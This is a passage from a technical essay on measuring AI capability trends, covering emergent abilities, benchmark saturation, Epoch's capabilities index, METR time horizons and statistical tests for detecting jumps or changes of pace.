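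When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic instead of requiring perfect answers, the sudden rise became gradual. Testing with more questions also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. A model that can answer 0.5% of questions will more often than not score zero on a test of 100. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice answers. This share would mean less if most tasks used those rules anyway. LaMDA's multiple-choice results are better evidence, because the jumps disappeared when they scored the probabilities that the model gave to each option.

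Researchers have deliberately produced a jump by changing the measure. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden quality Z rises smoothly but the test records only how often Z exceeds a threshold τ. Steady progress can then look like a sudden jump.

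Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answer as model size increased, even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because multiple-choice tests also showed jumps and have no long answers in which errors could accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that marking a choice right or wrong also imposes a threshold. Despite the word "mirage" in their title, they conclude only that some claimed jumps came from the choice of metric, and they explicitly do not rule out real ones.

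### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test results against loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at intervals during training. On MMLU and three other tests, models of all three sizes stayed at chance level until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. In the terms used for trends over time, this bend is a slope change, not a level shift. The same bend appeared when Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gave to the correct option.

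The Brier score, the squared-error measure used in forecasting, improved before the bend. This doesn't necessarily support the mirage side, because a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5 in the version Du and colleagues used. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half the error, though it is no better at picking the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) therefore argues that the debate should be about what a metric means relative to chance performance, not only about whether it is continuous.

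Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagreed with both sides. They trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes, most copies either had learned to add long numbers or hadn't, with few in between. This split remained when the copies were scored on a continuous metric. Yet the share of successful copies rose gradually as models grew. A researcher who trains one model at each size, which is the usual practice, can therefore get a smooth curve or a jump by luck. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful copies first appeared, well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

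The same thing happened when Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of an existing language model with half a billion parameters and retrained 80 copies on text that included some MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, and the rest scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With a model three times as large, every copy learned the format. If frontier models behave like this, a jump between two releases could come from a lucky training run after an unlucky one. Nobody has tested that, because it would mean paying for the same enormous training run many times.

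### Smooth averages over sudden learning

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it starts with those that are useful most often. In this account, each later skill is useful less often and lowers the average loss by less, so the loss falls smoothly even though the model acquires each skill abruptly.

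They built an artificial example with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. On any one subtask, the network made no progress for a while and then learned it quickly. The average over all 500 improved smoothly, because learning a rare subtask such as the hundredth changed it too little to notice.

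Real language models fit this picture only partly. In models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of some words improved suddenly at one size, but predictions of most words improved at several sizes. They explain this by proposing that most predictions draw on several skills. That is plausible but hard to refute, because enough small steps can reproduce any smooth curve. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes separate skills, finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with longer training.

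Training runs of single models give more direct evidence. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits changes in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters change, then groups training examples that improved together. In a model trained on three-digit addition, this revealed when the model learned to carry a digit. The ordinary loss curves did not show this, even those for individual examples.

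*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that continuous metrics smoothed out some of the original examples of sudden jumps, but that other researchers doubt how far this generalises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Anyone who tracks AI only through averages can miss a jump, because a broad index such as the ECI can rise in a straight line while one skill inside it, perhaps a dangerous one, appears within a single release.

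### Model size is not calendar time

Wei and Schaeffer compare models of different sizes, and Kangaslahti follows one model through training, so none of these experiments has dates on its horizontal axis. Whether the public record jumps also depends on how fast developers increase model size and training. Suppose a skill appears as training compute grows tenfold. If developers spread that growth over five releases in two and a half years, the record rises gradually. If one company makes the whole increase in a single release, the record jumps in a day, even if the skill improves smoothly with compute.

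The model size at which a jump appears can also change. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, did better on MMLU than GPT-3, with 175 billion, because of more training text and better filtering. A jump can also happen with no increase in size. On the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100.

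So the mirage argument doesn't show that jumps over time are illusions, nor do the original reports of emergence show that such jumps will happen. The reports do show that scores stuck at chance level are a poor guide to later scores. For example, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about three times as many parameters.

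### Is any scale the right one?

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that there is no scale of true ability to choose. To call one advance twice as big as another, we need a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius stands for the same increase in temperature. We can usually tell from benchmarks which of two models is better, but not by how much, because the last ten points on a test may require far more skill than the first ten, or far less.

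The ECI has the same problem. On its S-curve, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, because of the curve's shape. Epoch AI also tried a straight line with flat ends, which fitted the benchmark data about equally well. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference overall, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. It matters more for the size of individual gaps, which claims about jumps depend on.

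One of Lewis's examples uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, put the 50% time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier AI progress combined, but it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 doublings from one minute to 293. Lewis thinks the straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of the time horizon show the same trend on different scales.

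The two measures may also share a distortion, which would weaken the evidence that the pace really changed in 2024, when both sped up. Benchmarks released since then have curves about 1.5 times as steep on average, which would make steady progress look faster if the index's model failed to correct for it fully. METR's tasks switch from very short to longer ones near the point where its trend bends. Lewis calls the evidence for such a distortion far from conclusive.

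Some scales are useful even if they don't measure true ability, because their units can be converted into quantities that matter outside the test. For example, the gap between o3 and GPT-5 is 0.14 in the original units of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, or three months of progress at the usual pace. By the paper's conversion formulas, the same gap is equivalent to handling tasks about 1.7 times as long, or to using two to three times as much training compute with unchanged methods. An employer can compare the difference in task length with wages, and a laboratory can calculate the price of the extra compute.

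Each of these units has its own weakness:

- **Working hours** depend on who does the work. METR's own staff were about ten times faster at some tasks than the people it had recruited to time them. Lewis also suspects that human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, in which case the exponential curve would describe people more than AI.
- **Compute saved** measures efficiency. A model that matches an older one with a tenth of the compute is not ten times as capable.
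- **Money** is Lewis's least bad option, because people care about it directly. But spending lags behind ability and depends on prices and habits. One reader remarked that Anthropic's revenue, if its trend continued, would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Lewis's argument is convincing against claims such as "twice as capable", but not against the claim that tasks have become 1.7 times as long for a given group of workers. It applies partly to measurements in months ahead of trend. If a change of units only stretches or shifts the whole scale, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the gap from the trend and the monthly rise change by the same factor, so the number of months stays the same. If it stretches some parts of the scale more than others, as the change from accuracy per step to task success does, the result can go from zero to seven months.

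We can measure how long a record lasts before another model beats it without measuring the distances between scores. GPT-4's year at the top would be a year on any scale that ranked the models in the same order. However, this measure depends on when competitors release their models, and it can't be known on the day a model is released.

### How to choose

It is best to choose the scale, including the scoring rule, the unit and whether the axis is logarithmic, before looking at the new results. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models, which gives about 88,000 combinations. If only one in a thousand looked abrupt by chance, someone searching for jumps would find 88 of them. Someone who prefers smooth curves could search for those just as easily.

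The unit of measurement should fit the decision it informs. A security agency worried about attacks that require ten consecutive steps should measure completed attacks, because an attack that fails at step nine may do little harm. For the agency, a rise in the completion rate from 11% to 60% is a real increase in danger, even if accuracy per step improved steadily. A software company whose engineers check every step should instead measure accuracy per step, where the same progress appears gradual.

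It is better to report at least two scales, ideally one that counts finished tasks and one that gives partial credit. If both depart from their trends, the scoring rule probably isn't the cause. If only the count of finished tasks jumps, the models have probably improved at their usual pace and crossed a threshold, and the partial-credit score could have given the agency some warning. A single headline number would hide disagreements between measures, such as the one in TasteVal.

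## Joining short-lived benchmarks into one long series

Few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend, which analysts need in order to spot a departure from it. A benchmark separates models only when they score in its middle range. Once models score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out the same problem at the bottom, where a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. Models now improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle range.

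Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 of them as highly saturated. For each one, they compared the best model's score with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The standard error is how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the test had used other questions. An index near 1 means that the top five models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. The index doesn't use human performance, since models can outscore experts and still differ from each other.

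The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for benchmark size. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the best and fifth-best scores on a 400-question test are 90% and 88%. Without the adjustment, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points and the index is 0.44. With it, the test counts as if it had 20 questions, so the standard error rises to about 10 points and the index to 0.96. Removing the adjustment left the ranking of the benchmarks nearly unchanged, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The count of 29 also includes tests on which the leading models all do equally badly, and a new type of model could make those useful again.

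About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and the difference could be chance. Keeping the questions secret also made little difference to saturation. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires combining benchmarks. One way is to link them through models tested on several of them, and another is to measure every task by how long it takes a human.

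### Linking tests through shared models

The method behind the ECI gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and uses the S-curve described earlier to predict the model's score from them. Suppose two tests both have α = 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on the easier test, so its ability is 0. A middle model scores 88% on it, so its ability is 2. The middle model also scores 27% on the harder test, which means its ability is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. A new model scores 73% on the harder test, which puts its ability 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4. The old and new models never took the same test, but we now know that their abilities are 4 units apart.

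Because each estimate in the chain depends on earlier ones, a mistake in an older model's score can make a newer model look better than it is. If the middle model had scored 20% on the harder test instead of 27%, perhaps because someone tested it with worse tools, the harder test would have a difficulty of 3.4 and the new model an ability of 4.4.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces this danger by using many links at once. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and leaves out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A computer starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so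 the method doesn't force the series to rise steadily.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Ability and difficulty affect a score only through their difference, C − D, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every α would also leave the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its steepness to 1. A different choice would only shift or stretch the whole scale evenly, like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

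The frontier advances 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's gain is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The uncertainty in this pace affects any claim about a jump. A model 0.28 units above the trend is six months ahead at the central pace, five months at the fastest pace in the interval, and seven and a half at the slowest.

One reason to trust the combined score is that it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which are not part of the data behind the score. Of the 38 individual benchmarks, 18 shared enough models with METR to allow the same comparison, and they explained a median of 62%. A few explained more than the combined score did, but each of those shared at most 13 models with METR, and a high correlation can easily arise by chance with so few points.

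The method is weakest at the frontier, where people most want to use it. With α = 1, a model 4 units below a test's difficulty scores 1.8%, and a model 6 units below scores 0.2%, a difference that is hard to detect with 100 questions. Most scores on the newest and hardest benchmarks are this low, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates their difficulty. The capability of the first model to do well on such a benchmark may then be overestimated too, because the older tests it took are too easy to correct the error. Its estimated lead would shrink as later models' scores lowered the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

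### How Epoch AI calculates its index now

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible abilities for each model instead of a single best value. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, and each benchmark has its own noise level, so an erratic test counts for less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The scale has no maximum, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174.

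A steeper benchmark covers a shorter stretch of a long series but is better at separating models of similar ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but ARC-AGI is steeper. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, WeirdML stays informative for two and a half years and ARC-AGI for eleven months.

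The new method has its own weakness, which is that its results depend on the value substituted for a perfect score, as Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The S-curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. With α = 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Under least squares, the choice between these values would hardly matter, because they differ by less than one percentage point. The newest models tend to have the most perfect scores, so the choice could affect the end of the series.

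Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that a model's score can change without any new results for that model, because the fit uses all the data together. It also acknowledges that companies may publish only their best results or tune models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some tests itself to limit selective reporting, but this does little about tuning.

### What one number leaves out

A single number for a model's overall ability does not fully predict how well it does on each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and needed a second number to describe the pattern. He called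 it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

A jump in hacking skill alone would be especially easy to miss, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics as a typical model that scores 160 on the general index.

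Epoch AI rescales each of these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a one-off jump within a field but not whether the field is speeding up over the long run. If AI improved twice as fast in mathematics as elsewhere for five years, the rescaling would remove the difference.

### Human working time as the common scale

METR instead measured tasks by how long they take people. It timed software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human time, and for those METR relied on an expert's estimate.

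Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. To turn the results into a time horizon, METR (2026) fits a curve for each model:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%. The horizons METR gives for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6. On that curve, the model succeeds at 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

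The 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve rather than measured separately. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR (2026) pointed out in January.

The scale is also narrower than its unit suggests, because all the tasks involve software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found a similar trend overall, though the data for any one field were noisy. For video understanding, the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon means little there.

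### Few tasks at the top

The scale needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail, and these are expensive to make. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. Most of the removed tasks had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or let models cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31. No task lasts more than 30 hours.

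A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 came close to the end of this list. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, this more than twelvefold range covers almost 16 months of progress. A single score this uncertain can't show that a model is three or even six months ahead of trend.

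With so little data on long tasks, better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%.

Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably too high on average, because overestimated times are more likely to end up at the top of the list. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

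*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

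Both results can hold because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But it does change the date on which AI reaches a given horizon. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for a 40-hour task, for example, by about five months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would affect the slope.

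Adding more long tasks would help for a while, but Cotra, who now works at METR, doubts that the scale can be extended indefinitely. Several people can't easily share the work of debugging one fault, but they can fairly easily split up a project that would take one person a month. If most year-long projects are really collections of shorter ones, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any length, and its time horizon would suddenly stop being informative. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the abilities that METR tracks as getting harder to measure.

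### Eighteen scales instead of one

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) measures ability on 18 dimensions instead of one, most of them cognitive skills from psychological testing. Zhou and colleagues, who developed it, described each difficulty level on every dimension, from 0 to 5 and above. For spatial and physical reasoning, level 0 is copying text without regard to its layout, level 3 is picturing where a thrown ball will land in a light wind, and level 5 is writing assembly instructions for a complex machine. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ratings.

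An AI model's score on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, if no other dimension makes those questions harder. The levels have fixed descriptions, so adding other models doesn't change a model's score, as it can on the ECI. One dimension, Volume, resembles METR's scale, because each level stands for about ten times as much human working time as the one below.

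ADeLe's existing questions stop at level 5, which for Volume means at least 16 hours of work. Scores above that are extrapolations, so ADeLe also has trouble measuring the best models. It uses only text and allows no tools, and the 21 models scored so far include no Claude model. It also treats a question at level 5 on one dimension like one at level 5 on all of them, although the second is surely harder.

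Eighteen series, one for each dimension, would make it easier to notice a jump in a single skill, but they would also produce more false alarms. If an analyst tested each series with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%.

### Jumps that come from the construction

METR's January revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. On the old task list, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released three and a half months later, had one of 289 minutes. That is a rise of 1.07 doublings when the old trend predicted 0.66, so AI had gained about two months on the trend. On the new list, the same models had horizons of 214 and 320 minutes. That is a rise of 0.58 doublings when the new trend predicted 0.83, so AI had lost about a month. METR attributes the changes in the horizons mainly to the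 tasks and random variation.

The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust therefore holds for errors in the human completion times, but not for a change of tasks.

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon 1.3 doublings longer. The 131-day pace predicted just under 0.6 doublings, so Opus 4.6 appeared to be three months ahead of the trend. METR then recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. That is 0.56 doublings above Opus 4.5's earlier figure of 4 hours and 53 minutes, almost exactly on trend.

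Four AI research tasks account for nearly all of that difference. Depending on the task, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR considers the results legitimate because the model does well on optimisation problems in general. If that is right, the shorter list leaves out a real gain in one kind of work, while the full list makes that gain look general.

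The fitting method can have a similar effect. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, by up to a fifth for recent models. Such an error makes the trend too steep, so a later model that improved at the true pace would seem to be falling behind.

METR's scale also assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rises steadily, the horizon should jump quickly through the short range, but METR's formula smooths out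 this jump. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all 12 of their measures. Yet when they plotted ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, so the chart may track growing ability accurately even where its values in minutes are wrong.

An analyst who suspects a jump should therefore compare the old and new models on the same version of the index or task list, and keep dated copies, because later updates also change old scores. It also helps to recalculate the new model's lead with a few tasks removed at a time. If removing four tasks eliminates the lead, the analyst should examine those tasks before concluding that progress has accelerated in general.

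## Testing a series for a jump or a change of pace

A single high score is hard to interpret, even in a long series on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose scores on an invented test rise by 1 point a month, from 100 in month 0 to 118 in month 18, with a new model every three months. The model released in month 21 scores 128. The trend would put it at 121, so it is 7 months ahead. The score could be a lone outlier or the start of a level shift, or the pace could have changed after month 18. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for the next release.

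| Explanation of the 128 | Forecast for month 24 | Months ahead of the old trend by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lone outlier | 124 | 0 |
| Level shift | 131 | 7 |
| Slope change after month 18 | 138 | 14 |

With a slope change, the forecast is 138 because it repeats the 10-point rise in scores over the three months after month 18.

All three explanations fit the score of 128 perfectly, so the analyst has to wait for month 24. Even then the answer may be unclear. A level shift would give a score of 131, but that score also fits a pace of 2.2 points a month since month 18, if the model in month 21 happened to score 3.5 points above that trend. The two forecasts diverge slowly, reaching 134 and 137.5 in month 27.

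A plot that shows only records makes a lone outlier harder to recognise. If the record is 128 and the next model scores 124, that model never appears on the plot. An analyst should therefore also look at major releases that set no record.

### How unusual is one score?

The invented scores lie exactly on a line, but real ones scatter around their trend. A prediction interval is the range in which the next score should fall if the old trend continues. If earlier scores typically miss the line by s points, the interval is:

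predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² ÷ S)

Here n is the number of earlier releases, x is the month of the new one, m is the average month of the earlier ones, and S is the sum of the earlier months' squared distances from m. The multiplier t allows for s being estimated from only a few scores. For a 95% interval with seven earlier releases, t is 2.57, m is 9 and S is 252, so the range for month 21 is 121 ± 3.4 × s. If s is 1 point, the next score should fall between 117.6 and 124.4, and 128 is a clear departure from the trend. If s is 2.5 points, the range is 112.6 to 129.4, and 128 could be ordinary variation.

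The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new score. Without it, the formula gives the uncertainty of the trend line, which many charts show as a shaded band. With s at 2.5, that band runs from 115.6 to 126.4 in month 21, so anyone who compared the new score with the band would wrongly count 128 as a departure from the trend.

The trend line should also leave out the suspect score, because including it tilts the line towards that score. A line fitted to all eight scores has a slope of 1.19 points a month and reaches 123.9 in month 21, which makes the new model seem only 3.4 months ahead instead of 7.

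To judge Claude Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company compared it with a trend line fitted only to eight earlier Claude models. According to company figures quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of the model, the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above the same line, or less than a month ahead. That is roughly what one would expect if Mythos Preview was a lone outlier. But Opus and Mythos are separate product lines, so Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about how the next Mythos model would score.

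With only one high score, the estimated change of pace depends heavily on when the analyst assumes it began. In the invented series, if a second line must start where the old trend ends, the best-fitting one rises by 1.5 points a month for a break in month 12, 1.9 for month 15 and 3.3 for month 18. The estimate increases because a later break leaves fewer ordinary scores to offset the high one when fitting the second line.

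Anthropic's results varied just as much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the company's report on the model, gives factors from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the break date.

### Searching for a break

Once several releases have followed the suspect one, an analyst can test for a break. The Chow test, which takes its name from the economist Gregory Chow, compares one straight line through the whole series with two separate lines, one before a given date and one after it:

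F = ((E₁ − E₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (E₂ ÷ (n − 4))

E₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E₂ is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of scores. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so we test whether they fit much better. The formula divides by 2 because the second line adds a starting level and a slope, and by n − 4 because fitting two lines requires estimating four numbers.

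Suppose the score of 128 was the start of a level shift, the series continues to month 30, and scores scatter by about 1 point. If one line is fitted to all 11 scores, the squared errors add up to about 46. With separate lines before and after the shift, they add up to about 7, so F is 19.5. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 4.7 only 5% of the time.

The 4.7 threshold is valid only if the analyst had a reason to test that date before seeing the scores. Someone who tries every date and reports the best one will more often find a large F by chance. If each line must cover at least three releases, 11 scores allow six break dates. A simple correction is to divide the 5% risk by six, which raises the threshold to 10.2, but this is stricter than necessary because neighbouring dates give similar results. A more exact method is to simulate thousands of series with the same scatter and no break,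 search each for its best break, and count how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real data.

An F of 19.5 passes even the strict threshold. But the second line needs at least three releases, because a line through two points always fits perfectly, so the test can't give a result before month 27. A large F also doesn't show what kind of break occurred, so the analyst has to compare the two lines. Parallel lines with a gap between them indicate a level shift, while a steeper second line indicates a change of pace.

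Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a search of this kind on the ECI. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 break dates, fitting two lines that met at each date. The lines fit best with a break on 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speed-up of 1.85 times. To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeated the search on random resamples of the data. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date was March 2023 to August 2024. A similar search on METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%.

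Epoch AI compared the broken line with a single straight one using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise a fit for every number it estimates. The broken line did better on both, and it also did better in 90% of the resamples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. However, both measures count the break date as one extra number, which only roughly accounts for the search over 5,000 dates. The resamples show how much the result depends on particular AI models, but not how often a series with no break would produce the same result.

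Because Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, its search cannot identify a level shift. Running it on the invented level shift, with scores up to month 30, gives a rise in pace of about half in month 14. The pace in that series never changed, and the shift came seven months later. The steeper line starts early because it has to reach the higher scores without a gap.

### How often the alarm is false

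Measuring how often such a search finds a break that isn't there requires data in which nothing changed, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used artificial data. In a typical run, 600 imaginary models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a quarter of the 30 available benchmarks. The models' ability rose steadily until a set date and then accelerated. The researchers estimated ability from the benchmark scores alone, fitted a line with one break, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a chosen factor.

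With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. It detected larger accelerations only slightly sooner. Noise had a much larger effect, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

But when the researchers ran the method on series without acceleration, it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. The researchers call the method ad hoc and recommend using it, together with other evidence, to decide what to investigate further.

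On real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of 2, so strictly speaking the detector didn't flag it. This is more a weakness of the threshold than evidence against the break, because even if the pace exactly doubles, the measured ratio will be below 2 about half the time. The April date matches Epoch AI's result, but the ECI grew out of this paper and uses much of the same data, so the match is only weak confirmation.

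A lower false-alarm rate is possible, at least in simulations. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, tested a detector for a different pattern, in which acceleration keeps increasing. It raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of simulated series and caught 85% to 95% of those that had the pattern. Orban hasn't tested it on real AI scores, since that would require longer and more consistent series than exist. The rates can't be compared directly with those of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, because the two detectors were tested on different simulated data.

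### Judging curves by their forecasts

If the pace of progress rises a little every month, a smooth curve might describe it better than a line with one break. But a curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, whether or not it describes anything real. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore compared curves on data it had not used to fit them.

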